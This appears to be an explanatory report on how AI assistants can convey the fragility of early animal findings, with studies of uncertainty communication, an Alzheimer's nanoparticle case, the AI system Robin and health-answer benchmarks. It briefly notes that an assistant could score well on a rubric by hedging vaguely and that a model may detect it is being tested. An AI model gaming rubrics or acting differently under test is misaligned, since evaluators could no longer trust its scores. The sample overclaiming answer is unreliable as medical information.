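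### Numerical ranges and vague words

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, compared numbers and words as ways to express uncertainty. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one text, an official report estimated that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some participants saw only this figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower."

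The table shows the combined effects in standard deviations, compared with giving no uncertainty.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The team then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, without significantly reducing trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Adding only the word "estimated" had no significant effect.

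Readers were much less sensitive to the amount of uncertainty. In one online experiment, the team halved or doubled the range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot." None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed to readers. The team suggests that readers who saw a range had no context for judging whether it was wide.

These experiments concerned uncertainty about a statistic, not the quality of the evidence behind it. If an assistant gave the confidence interval for the invented mouse experiment, it would describe the uncertainty about the effect in mice but not whether patients would respond. The precise numbers might even make the compound sound better tested than it is.

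### When an AI system shows its confidence

If an AI system expresses uncertainty well, users should accept more of its correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones, but this often doesn't happen. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people who had college degrees and experience with language models but no medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also open links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three groups saw, respectively, a single percentage for the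 whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and colored highlighting on uncertain words.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. But the displays did change what people did:

- Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.
- The single percentage made people slightly less confident in their own answers, without changing how often they agreed with the AI.
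- The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers more, and also made them check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty.

Participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, whichever display they had. One likely reason is that the uncertainty estimates came from the model, and the team deliberately didn't select answers for which those estimates were good. If a model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, showing that confidence can't help users find them. The experiment is evidence against displaying such estimates without checking them, but it doesn't show whether well-calibrated ones would help. With only 48 people in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a modest change in accuracy.

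Phrasing may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Users can also infer more confidence from a fluent answer than the model's own estimate justifies. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The models' confidence was much better calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

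Conveying a model's confidence accurately would close only part of the gap between readers' confidence and the model's accuracy, because models can be overconfident themselves. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one type of question and reports 70% confidence, but its explanations leave readers 85% sure. Better wording could bring readers down to 70%, which is still 10 points too high.

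According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help users identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources offer little support. For example, if an assistant writes "this compound helps with Alzheimer's" and links to a mouse study, the link could reassure a user who never opens it.

### Whether readers ignore caveats or lose trust

In the experiments, even meaningless caveats changed how readers saw the researchers, which counts against the simple objection that readers skip caveats. The greater risk is that readers take a caveat as a general signal of caution and don't adjust to its specific content.

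A generic disclaimer, such as a notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes, may make users more careful overall. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which disclaimers about language models' limitations reduced excessive trust. But a notice that is the same under every answer can't help users tell a compound tested only in mice from an approved drug.

A specific caveat can distinguish an experimental compound from an approved drug. For example, "Researchers have tried this compound in one experiment, on 20 mice" would not be true of the approved drug. In the first experiment by Bott and colleagues, specific caveats lowered perceived confidence by about 5 points more than general ones, which gives some support for using them. However, each specific caveat also contained the general one and was longer, so the specific detail may not explain the whole difference.

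Another objection is that admitting uncertainty breeds distrust. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, vague warnings reduced trust in the number by about half a standard deviation and trust in its source by about a fifth of one. Numerical ranges had little effect on either. Some loss of trust in a number is reasonable if the reader had assumed it was exact. Losing trust in an honest source is harmful, but the loss in these experiments was small.

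Other studies have had mixed results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range instead of a single number. People may react differently to a forecast of deaths than to an unemployment figure.

Leaving out caveats can also damage trust. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats*, an opinion piece, argues that even phrases such as "a single study showed" can convey too much certainty, and that readers become cynical when later results contradict the first. The experiments above measured reactions soon after reading, so they can't show whether caveats protect trust over years. Bott and colleagues point out that people tend to remember the gist of a story, so they may forget a caveat that comes after the main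 claim.

### What professionals look for in animal evidence

A specific limit is most useful when it bears on the reader's decision, and even professionals differ on which limits matter. For their September 2026 study, Vasu and colleagues interviewed 13 people for about an hour each: five researchers who use animals to develop treatments, two who study basic biology, four people who work on animal welfare and two who work in regulation or ethics. None was a practicing doctor, and the study relied on people's own accounts of how they work.

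The regulators valued independent replication, detailed study reports and compliance with formal laboratory standards. Drug developers paid more attention to biological responses and the choice of animal model. One professor skipped papers if they relied on behavioral tests that seemed irrelevant to the human condition. Some participants also used journal reputation or citation counts as a shortcut, although journal rankings didn't predict replication in the Brazilian project. Assessors could still disagree when using formal checklists. One participant described trained assessors spending two to three hours debating whether a single study had a high or moderate risk of bias.

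To compare animals with people, participants looked for similarities in the biological mechanism, the disease model and the outcome. They found physiological measurements easier to compare than thinking or behavior, which is a problem for anyone judging a memory test in mice. Studies of nominally the same disease can also measure different outcomes. A cancer experiment in animals may measure whether tumors shrink, while a study of patients measures five-year survival.

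Participants often couldn't find the information they needed. Papers left out basic details such as species, strain, sex, dose and the number of animals. Failed experiments were even harder to find, and one researcher thought most were missing from the literature. A drug developer wanted effect sizes, dose-response data, and data on how reliably each animal model had predicted human results.

Participants wanted AI tools to list each experiment in a paper separately, link every claim to the passage that supports it, and help explain why similar studies disagree. They also wanted to know which databases a tool had searched and when it was last updated, because a user can check a cited study far more easily than notice a missing one. Vasu and colleagues add that a tool should distinguish between a detail the paper never reported and one the tool failed to extract. Otherwise, a user who finds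 "blinding" left blank, for example, won't know which happened.

One participant had largely replaced manual searching with AI, while another had stopped using it to find papers after too many invented references. The first participant worried that AI might systematically make animal findings seem more relevant to people than the studies justify. This was one person's concern, not a measured error rate, but checking references wouldn't reliably catch this problem.

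## What an AI answer about an early finding should say

An assistant can cite real papers, quote them correctly and still claim more than the experiments support. To avoid this, it has to work out which claims the evidence supports before it words the answer.

### Permitted claims and the stronger ones beyond them

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) divides a scientific claim into four parts. The hypothesis is the idea, such as "the compound improves memory." The strength is how much the claim asserts, from a possible effect to a general law. The boundary is where the claim applies, such as one strain of mice. The status is how far the idea has progressed: possible, supported, demonstrated or ready for use. An assistant can get one part wrong and the rest right. If the compound has been tested only in mice, "Early evidence supports using the compound in patients" has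 a cautious status but the wrong boundary.

Li pairs each claim that the evidence supports with a stronger one that it doesn't. For the mouse paper, the evidence supports the claim that treated mice found a hidden platform faster in one experiment, but not the claim that the compound improves memory in people with Alzheimer's. An answer that states both claims this way shows the reader the limits of the evidence.

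Li decides whether the evidence permits a claim by comparing the support the claim needs with the support it has. Support depends on how directly an experiment tested the claim, whether someone independent checked it, whether the result recurred, how large the effect was and whether anyone found counterexamples. Li calls a shortfall "epistemic debt." Researchers can remove it by gathering new evidence, or a writer can make the claim weaker or narrower.

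The compound may help people, but the mouse paper isn't enough evidence to say that it does. Li's method is to choose the strongest claim that the evidence supports, so it also rules out needless hedging, such as writing that a proven drug "might possibly help."

Li arranges claims on a ladder of seven levels. The last column applies it to the memory compound.

| Level | Evidence required | What it would permit |
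|---|---|---|
| 0 | Consistency with earlier research | The compound might improve memory |
| 1 | A model or simulation | A computer model predicts that it reaches its target |
| 2 | A controlled experiment | It improved memory scores in these mice |
| 3 | An independent repeat | Another laboratory found the same in such mice |
| 4 | Experiments that interfere with the proposed mechanism | It works by blocking a particular protein |
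| 5 | Repeats under many conditions | It improves memory across strains, ages and tests |
| 6 | Proof of safety and efficacy in use | It can treat patients |

The mouse paper supports a claim at level 2, but a headline about a new treatment is a claim at level 6. A finding could reach level 5 without anyone testing a person, so an answer has to name the species at every level. The ladder also doesn't include the odds that a finding will move up. Li offers it as a template for each field to fill in, and the only simulation in Li's paper uses invented values. Nobody has yet shown that the framework makes AI answers more accurate.

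### How GRADE handles indirect evidence

Medical reviewers already use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, publication bias or indirectness, and they can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

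Evidence is indirect when it answers a slightly different question from the one asked. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials examining social comparison* lists the four points reviewers check: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. For the user's parent, the memory experiment is indirect on at least two of these, because the subjects were mice and the outcome was swimming to a platform.

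Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues (2018), in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*, adapted GRADE to animal studies. Reviewers using their approach start with a question about patients and turn to animal studies only if human evidence is missing or very weak. They then write a matching question about animals and judge how indirect the evidence is for each question. In the paper's example, the human question is whether probiotics prevent infections, organ failure and death in patients with severe inflammation of the pancreas. The animal question also includes damage to the pancreas seen under a microscope. An experiment that measured this damage could answer the animal question directly and still be very indirect evidence about organ failure in patients. An assistant can likewise give separate judgments about mice and patients instead of averaging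 them.

Reviewers don't agree on how much to lower certainty when applying animal findings to people. *Effect of Ghrelin on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of heart failure experiments in rats and mice, lowers every rating by one level. *A CE/TA-stratified systematic review and evidence map of matcha and green tea* doesn't let animal evidence raise certainty about benefits in people at all. The choice matters because GRADE ties wording to certainty. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably reduces" it at moderate certainty, and "may reduce" it at low certainty, and its effects are "very uncertain" at very low certainty.

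If a set of animal experiments started with a high certainty rating and had no other faults, lowering the rating one level for indirectness would let an answer say "probably" about patients. That is far too strong when only about one in 20 treatments tested in animals has won approval. "Very uncertain" fits better for one small experiment like the mouse study, but it could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. Hooijmans and colleagues list the use of indirectness to predict translation as unfinished work, so an answer still needs a base rate.

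### What to include and what to drop

Li's boundary, GRADE's questions about indirectness, and the evidence on replication and approval suggest that an answer about an early finding should include six elements.

| Element | Example for the memory compound | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Species or cell type, inside the main claim | "improved memory scores in mice" | Reading a mouse result as a human one |
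| Sample and design | "one experiment with ten treated mice" | Imagining a large trial |
| Whether anyone has repeated it | "I searched today and found no repeat" | Treating a first result as settled |
| Likely shrinkage | "a repeat would probably find a smaller effect" | Trusting the published size |
| Stage of human testing | "I found no tests in people" | Expecting a doctor to prescribe it |
| Base rate | "about one in 20 treatments tested in animals has won approval" | Judging the odds from the paper alone |

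The answer should name the species in the same sentence as the main claim, because readers may remember that sentence and forget the next one. It should also say what the researchers measured. For example, "improved memory scores in mice" is more accurate than "treated Alzheimer's in mice."

"I found no repeat" is safer than "nobody has repeated it," because a search can miss studies and many failed repeats are never published. It is usually enough to say that the effect will probably be smaller in a repeat, without saying by how much. The 85% drop in effect size in the cancer project came from a different field, so quoting it for a memory test would make a rough expectation look like a measurement.

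When space is short, the answer should keep the details that could change the reader's decision. A patient's relative needs the species and the stage of human testing first, then the approval rate. The answer can leave out the number of mice, because no plausible number would make the compound available. A scientist repeating the experiment needs the sample, the design and any earlier repeats, but not the approval rate. If there is room for only one sentence, "It improved memory scores in mice, and I found no tests in people" works for almost anyone.

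### A real case: nanoparticles that clear amyloid-beta

In *Rapid amyloid-β clearance and cognitive recovery through multivalent modulation*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested tiny hollow particles designed to help clear amyloid-beta from the brain. Each particle carries about 40 copies of a protein fragment that binds to LRP1, a receptor that moves amyloid-beta from the brain into the blood. The team argues that moderately strong binding keeps the receptor working, while very strong binding causes it to be broken down. Particles with no fragments or with 200 had no clear effect on amyloid-beta, which fits this idea.

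The mice carried human mutations that made them produce plaques. Two hours after an injection, their brains contained about half as much amyloid-beta as those of untreated mice. After 12 hours, brain scans showed a 46% drop, and images of whole brains made transparent showed a drop of 41%. In a separate memory experiment, mice got three daily injections and began a water maze about a week later. They did better than untreated plaque-forming mice and about as well as normal ones, and the advantage remained six months later.

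A summary of the abstract would miss two problems with the paper's numbers. The abstract gives the two-hour drop as nearly 45%, but the concentrations in the results (8,604 falling to 4,236 nanograms per milliliter) give 51%. Chen and colleagues also write that the amyloid-beta lost from the brain matches the extra amount in the blood almost entirely. But with the volumes they assume, the brain lost roughly 1,500 to 2,000 nanograms and the blood gained roughly 900 to 1,350, which is between 45% and 90% of the loss. The true share is probably lower, because they measured plasma, which makes up only about half of blood. Neither problem undermines the finding that amyloid-beta fell, but an assistant should report a drop of "about 40% to 50%" and leave out the claim about matching amounts.

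The small groups are a bigger concern. The scans and transparent brains came from three mice per group. In a simple comparison of two groups of three, a difference has to be about 2.3 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant result will look very large. The maze groups were larger, with at least 11 mice at first and at least six after six months. With six per group, a simple comparison could still miss a difference of more than one standard deviation, so "about as well as normal mice" doesn't prove a full recovery. The article mentions neither random assignment nor blinded scoring.

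In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study of amyloid-β clearance in a mouse model*, four experts disagreed about how impressive the result was. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh would not call it a breakthrough. She criticized the small groups and a statistical error called pseudoreplication, which is counting several measurements from one animal as if they came from different animals. The blood vessel analysis may be an example. It drew on three experiments with six or seven vessels each, and treating every vessel as independent would increase the sample size from three to about 20.

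Francesco Aprile of Imperial College London found the speed and strength of the effect striking, but wanted safety studies and tests in larger animals before any human trial. Íris Luz Batalha of the University of Bath, who had worked with some of the team, called the approach exciting and noted that particles of this kind face extra regulatory hurdles. Julia Dudley of Alzheimer's Research UK thought it too early to say whether the method would work in people.

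Barcelona Science Park's *Scientists from IBEC manage to reverse Alzheimer’s in mice using nanoparticles* (2025) is a press release on the study. Its headline passes the simplest test by including "in mice," but it is still flawed under Li's distinction between literal and implied claims. "Reverse Alzheimer's" suggests that the same could happen in a patient, although these mice have plaques and memory problems, not the whole human disease. The release also quotes a researcher who puts the drop at 50% to 60% after one hour, which is larger and faster than the paper reports.

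The study supports two claims at level 2 of Li's ladder, that the particles lowered amyloid-beta in these mice and that treated mice did better in the maze. It doesn't fully establish how the particles work. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice lacking particular genes in particular cells could help test the mechanism, and results from those mice would be evidence for a claim at level 4.

### Three answers to the same question

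Suppose a user asks, "Have scientists found a way to reverse Alzheimer's?" The answers below describe the evidence as of October 2025. An assistant answering later should first search for replications and human trials.

A poor answer repeats the press release:

> Yes! Scientists have reversed Alzheimer's with just three injections of nanoparticles. The treatment removes up to 60% of the toxic protein within an hour and restores memory for months.

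An answer about an early finding can mislead by leaving out that the study was done in mice, presenting the largest number as the finding, and describing a better maze score as restored memory. It can do this even if every sentence has a genuine citation.

An overcautious answer avoids these errors and tells the user almost nothing:

> This was only a mouse study, and mouse studies can't tell us anything about people. Please consult a healthcare professional.

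The first sentence is false, because mouse research helped scientists design the amyloid antibodies now in use. The answer would also be the same for a careful experiment and a careless one.

A good answer is specific about both the result and its limits:

> Three injections of nanoparticles lowered amyloid-beta and improved memory scores in mice, but nobody has tested them in people. The memory test used at least 11 mice per group, and the benefit lasted six months in a smaller number of mice. Other laboratories still need to repeat the work, and effects often shrink when they do. Across all diseases, about one in 20 treatments tested in animals has won approval, and Alzheimer's drugs have done worse. The study does give researchers a new way to try to clear amyloid-beta.

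The same evidence leads to different answers for different readers. For someone whose mother has Alzheimer's, the most useful information is what she can get now:

> I'm sorry, but these injections can't help your mother now. Researchers have tried them only in mice, and most treatments at this stage never become medicines. If her Alzheimer's is at an early stage, her doctor can tell you whether lecanemab or donanemab might suit her. Both drugs modestly slow the decline and can cause brain swelling and bleeding.

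A journalist needs wording that the study supports and questions for the researchers:

> The study supports a headline like "Nanoparticles clear Alzheimer's protein and improve memory scores in mice." "Reverses Alzheimer's" goes too far, because these mice have only part of the disease. Outside experts disagreed about the result, and one criticized the small groups and the statistics. You could ask the team whether they assigned the mice at random, whether the people running the maze knew which mice had received the particles, and who plans to repeat the experiment.

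A laboratory scientist can use the technical detail:

> In 12-month-old APP/PS1 mice, brain amyloid-beta was 51% lower than in sham-treated mice at 2 hours (ELISA). At 12 hours the drop was 46% by PET and 41% by volume in cleared tissue, with three mice per group. The maze groups initially had at least 11 mice each, then at least 6 at 18 months. The article reports no randomization or blinding. The main maze comparison used saline as the control, so it can't separate the effect of the LRP1 ligand from that of the particle. Before relying on the effect size, I would repeat the maze test with ligand-free particles as a control, blinded scoring and the mouse as the unit of analysis.

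The relative's version leaves out the sample size and the scientist's leaves out the approval rate, but both name the mice immediately.

### When the user asks for a guess about people

Some users will accept all this and still ask, "But what do you think would happen in a person?" The assistant should offer a careful guess rather than refuse, because that guess is better than the one they would make alone. It should say that it is extrapolating, name the assumption it makes in applying mouse results to people, and explain what would prove that assumption wrong.

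These parts have names in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which *GroundWork* builds into software. The grounds are the evidence, the warrant is the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim, and the backing is the reason to accept that assumption. A qualifier limits the claim, and a rebuttal states when the claim would fail.

For the nanoparticles, the grounds are the maze results. The warrant is the assumption that clearing amyloid-beta through LRP1 would protect memory in people as it seemed to in mice. The antibodies provide some backing, since they also clear amyloid and slow decline in patients. But their benefit is modest, so even successful nanoparticles might not come close to restoring normal memory. This limit is the most informative part of the guess, and an assistant could not have inferred it from the mouse paper alone.

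Several things could break the warrant. Chen and colleagues point out that human receptors and cell membranes differ from those of mice, and that mice don't fully reproduce the blood vessel damage seen in patients. Patients may also have lost brain cells that no amount of clearing will bring back. An answer could put it this way:

> I suspect this won't become a treatment. Even if the particles cleared amyloid-beta in people, any benefit would probably be smaller than in the mice. I would be more pessimistic if they failed to clear it in larger animals, and much more optimistic if a trial in patients showed slower memory loss.

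Naming these results in advance also makes the guess easier to check and update.

### Robin and a drug candidate proposed by AI

An AI system may also be the source of the early finding. FutureHouse, a research organization, built Robin, a group of AI agents that search the literature, propose experiments and analyze the data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, a layer of cells behind the retina may get worse at clearing away debris. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more debris, and people carried out the experiments.

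The best performer was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The team's abstract describes the result as a "novel treatment." FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), says Robin can "pre-clinically validate novel treatments for any human disease."

The experiment was much narrower than those phrases imply. The researchers gave ripasudil to a line of human retinal cells in a dish, waited an hour, added fluorescent beads and measured how many the cells took up over the next three hours. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what the cells clear away in the eye, but the team used beads because they were available. The 2025 preprint reports no tests of ripasudil in animals or in patients with the disease.

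The size of the effect is also uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysis included an extra step to remove background signal, but the team describes that signal as minimal, so the step doesn't obviously explain the gap. An assistant should report both numbers. It shouldn't conclude that ripasudil is more potent than the runner-up, because the team tested ripasudil at five times the concentration.

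FutureHouse added in May 2026 that the version published in *Nature* includes validation in human retinal cells taken more directly from tissue. This strengthens the claim about cells but doesn't show that ripasudil preserves anyone's sight. Nature Asia reports that the team says such treatments would need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and the team also called for further validation in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

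A fair one-sentence answer would be "Ripasudil made human retinal cells in a dish take up more test beads, but this doesn't show that it helps people with macular degeneration." The warning matters more than usual because the drug is already on the market for glaucoma. Its record there is useful evidence about safety, but a reader could wrongly take its approval for glaucoma as evidence that it works for macular degeneration.

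An assistant shouldn't rate the evidence differently because of who proposed the drug. But Li counts independence as part of the support for a claim, and Robin both suggested the drug and produced the larger estimate of its effect. A repeat of the experiment by a laboratory with no connection to FutureHouse would add more support than another analysis by Robin.

### Objections to this kind of answer

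An assistant can keep its answer short by including only the limits that bear on the reader's decision. Adding all six elements to every reply would bury the answer, and a long list of caveats gives a missing human trial the same prominence as a minor technical detail. The most important element takes only two words, "in mice," and in experiments, caveats barely reduced readers' interest.

**The base rate may come from the wrong group.** Approval rates differ widely between disease areas. A narrow group fits the treatment better but often has too few cases to be reliable. One remedy is to blend its rate with the overall one:

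blended rate = (approvals in the narrow group + k × overall rate) / (treatments in the narrow group + k)

Here k is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in number of treatments. In the data from Ineichen and colleagues, three of 15 cancer treatments won approval. With k = 20 and an overall rate of 5%, the cancer estimate falls from 20% to about 11%. For mental health, where none of 16 treatments won approval, the estimate rises from zero to about 3%. The choice of k is a judgment, so an answer should name the group it used and round the result, for example to "roughly one in ten" instead of "11.4%."

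**"Only in mice" can dismiss sound work.** "In mice" is enough to state the scope of a finding, and adding "only" implies that the finding is weak. Three different methods showed that the nanoparticles lowered amyloid-beta, so a simple measurement error is unlikely, even though the groups were small and one team did all the work. An answer can say this and still express doubt that the particles will help patients.

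**Evidence of harm may justify action sooner than evidence of benefit.** Hooijmans and colleagues note that when a substance has no expected benefit, animal studies may be the only relevant data on its dangers and can directly inform decisions about patients. It would be unethical to test a suspected poison on people to find out whether it harms them.

The difference lies in the costs of being wrong. Acting is worthwhile when:

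probability that the effect occurs in people > cost of acting / gain if the effect is real

Suppose mouse studies suggest that a food additive damages the kidneys, and there is a 10% chance that it does so in people. If preventing the damage is worth 100 times the burden of avoiding the additive, avoiding it makes sense at any probability above 1%, so 10% is enough. Now suppose an experimental drug also has a 10% chance of working. If a real benefit is worth four times the burden of taking the drug, including money and side effects, the probability would have to exceed 25%, so 10% is not enough to justify taking it.

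This asymmetry applies to advice, not to how an assistant describes the evidence. Most substances that cause cancer in rodents don't appear to do so in people, so "this additive is toxic" would overstate the evidence as much as "this drug works." An assistant should write that the additive damaged the kidneys of mice, that the risk to people is uncertain, and that avoiding it is easy.

The threshold also rises when the precaution has a serious downside. If the suspect substance is a medicine that controls someone's epilepsy, stopping it could cause seizures. Counting that downside as 30 units instead of 1 raises the threshold to 30%, so a 10% chance of kidney damage no longer justifies stopping. In that case, the assistant should tell the user to keep taking the medicine and ask their doctor whether a kidney test would be worthwhile.

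## How to test whether AI systems convey fragility well

Developers can't read every answer an assistant gives about preclinical findings, so they have to rely on scores to test it. Several existing measures would detect some failures to convey fragility, but nobody appears to have built one for preclinical findings.

Suppose an assistant reads the paper on 20 mice and answers, "The compound improves memory and is a promising treatment for Alzheimer's." The table shows how that answer would rate on each kind of measure.

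| Measure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no coding of overgeneralization | The present-tense claim "improves memory" | "Improved memory," with no mention of mice |
| Graded scoring against cited sources | A conclusion stronger than the cited papers support | A failed repeat that the assistant never cited |
| Strength label | An answer that calls the evidence strong | Evidence that is strong for mice and weak for patients |
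| Probability score | A stated 60% chance of approval | Hopeful wording around a sensible number |
| Expert rubric | Any error the experts listed | Any error they didn't think of |
| Check of the study's methods | A conclusion from a badly run experiment | A careful experiment described too broadly |

SmoothScore, the graded method, covers only conclusions that combine several pieces of evidence, so it mostly doesn't apply to a summary of a single mouse paper. Strength labels can reward an assistant that always gives the same answer. In the test by Fu and colleagues, calling every conclusion "moderate" would have matched the human label 64% of the time, while three open models that labeled the conclusions directly matched it 64% to 69% of the time.

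The usual automatic scores for plain-language summaries are even less suitable. *Abstracts or full text?* (Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız, 2026) scored summaries of biomedical papers on word overlap with a human summary, ease of reading and consistency with the source. Summaries written from abstracts did better overall than those written from full papers. But none of the 11 scores is designed to check the species or the strength of the evidence, and deleting "in mice" would barely change the word overlap. A developer who relied on these scores could switch to abstracts without noticing the lost caveats.

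### HealthBench and its items on uncertainty

OpenAI's HealthBench scores health answers with rubrics, lists of criteria that experts write for each case. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion can add or subtract up to ten points. An answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible, and negative totals count as zero.

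Responding under uncertainty is one of HealthBench's seven themes. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe an item in which a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The rubric awards five points for appropriate hedging and five for answering the question and recommending professional advice. Their company's assistant earned all ten by declining to diagnose, listing possible causes and recommending a consultation.

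That reply is sensible for a headache. But if a rubric for the mouse compound used the same two criteria, an assistant could score well by hedging vaguely and recommending a doctor, without telling the user that nobody has tested the compound in people.

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version for clinicians, which OpenAI released in April. About a third of its 525 tasks come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), counts 78 tasks on medical research, the category closest to a question about a mouse paper. On these, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 67 out of 100. Specialist physicians with web access and unlimited time, but no AI, scored 56.

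Those scores combine all the rubric's criteria, so they don't show how often answers overstated an early finding. A developer could measure this better by scoring only the criteria about uncertainty and evidence, and by adding cases about animal studies.

### VERIRAG's check of a study's methods

An answer can match a paper perfectly even if the experiment was poor. *VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also examines each study's methods. A language model applies up to 11 checks to each source, such as whether the sample fits the population in the claim and whether the researchers justified the sample size.

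VERIRAG scores each source's quality by averaging the results of the checks that apply to it. It gives less weight to sources that repeat earlier text, which would help when a press release and three news stories describe the same experiment. It then weighs supporting sources against opposing ones and accepts the claim if the result passes a threshold, which is meant to be higher for bolder claims.

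VERIRAG's check on the sample could catch a claim that applies mouse results to patients. Its other checks suit animal research less well. VERIRAG correctly rejected a claim from a retracted paper about the lungs of rats with high blood pressure, partly because the paper reported no sample size calculation. But none of the 427 Alzheimer's mouse publications in the Edinburgh review reported one either, so this check would fail all of them, however carefully the experiments were done. No check specifically covers random assignment or blinded scoring, the safeguards that matter most in a mouse memory test.

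Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims, of which only about five were valid. They used macro F1, which averages performance on valid and invalid claims and has a maximum of 1. VERIRAG scored between 0.53 and 0.65, depending on how much later evidence it received, and four other systems scored between 0.32 and 0.53. However, rejecting every claim would score about 0.49, better than most of the other systems. The researchers also counted "uncertain" as a rejection, and the test had too few valid claims to show whether VERIRAG rejects sound research too often.

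In one error, VERIRAG accepted an overgeneralized claim that low oxygen causes inflammation in "all" types of artery plaque, although the paper's figure showed no significant response in early plaques. The system had read the researchers' description of the figure but couldn't examine the figure itself.

### A proposed test with matched texts

Nobody has run the test proposed here. It would measure whether an assistant's answer changes when the evidence changes and stays the same when only the wording of the source changes.

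Testers would start by inventing a compound and writing a short paper about it. The outcome should make sense in both animals and people, so blood sugar would work better than a swimming maze. Each paper would have three versions:

- The compound lowered blood sugar in 20 mice.
- It lowered blood sugar by the same amount in 20 adults with type 2 diabetes.
- It did so in two trials with 1,000 adults each.

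The first two versions would differ only in species, and the last two in the stage of testing, including the number of people and the trial design.

Each version would also come in two forms, one with a plain abstract and one with an inflated abstract, but with identical methods and results. The two abstracts should be about the same length, like the matched pairs Yun and colleagues used, so that length couldn't explain a difference in the responses.

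Finally, the assistant would summarize the paper, synthesize it with four other short papers (including a failed replication), and answer a user who asks whether the compound will help his father. With three versions, two abstracts and these three requests, each invented finding would produce 18 answers.

Before seeing any answers, testers would write down the strongest claim each version supports. They would then record two kinds of error separately. An answer overclaims if it goes beyond that claim, for example by telling the son that a mouse result will help his father. It needlessly downgrades evidence if it dismisses findings that deserve weight, for example by calling two large trials too preliminary to show whether the compound lowers blood sugar. Leaving out a minor detail to keep an answer short would count as neither.

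Testers need to keep the two error rates separate because an average can hide opposite faults. An assistant that is always enthusiastic might overclaim on 90% of the mouse papers and never downgrade a large trial, while one that doubts everything might never overclaim but downgrade 90% of the large trials. Both would have an average error rate of 45%.

Comparing the assistant's answers on the inflated and plain abstracts would show how much its sources' wording leads it to overclaim. If it overclaims on 40% of the mouse papers with inflated abstracts and 15% of those with plain ones, the inflated wording accounts for 25 percentage points. Testers could also add a version in which six laboratories repeated the mouse result. The assistant should then express more confidence about mice but only slightly more about the father.

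Invented papers are tidier than real ones, and a model may detect that it is being tested, so developers would also need a set of real findings.

### Where right answers can come from

Testers know what the evidence in an invented paper supports because they wrote the paper. If they use a real finding, they also need to know whether later studies confirmed it.

**Completed replications** show whether a finding recurred, but few exist. The Brazilian project has 45 experiments with valid repeats, of which nine replicated on the strictest test. If a model ranked those experiments with an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.91, so the model might be no better than guessing. The experiments also cover only three laboratory methods, and a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

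**Later trial outcomes** are closer to what a patient wants to know. But half of the treatments in Ineichen and colleagues' data never reached a human study, and companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons. Success is also rare. If 5% of treatments are approved, an assistant that always answers 5% gets a very good Brier score without reading anything, and it could take hundreds of treatments to show that another assistant does better.

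Well-known failures are easier to collect. For example, the claims that Tayebi Arasteh assembled include 395 medical practices that were standard until randomized trials overturned them. But an assistant that doubts everything would score well on a test made only of such reversals.

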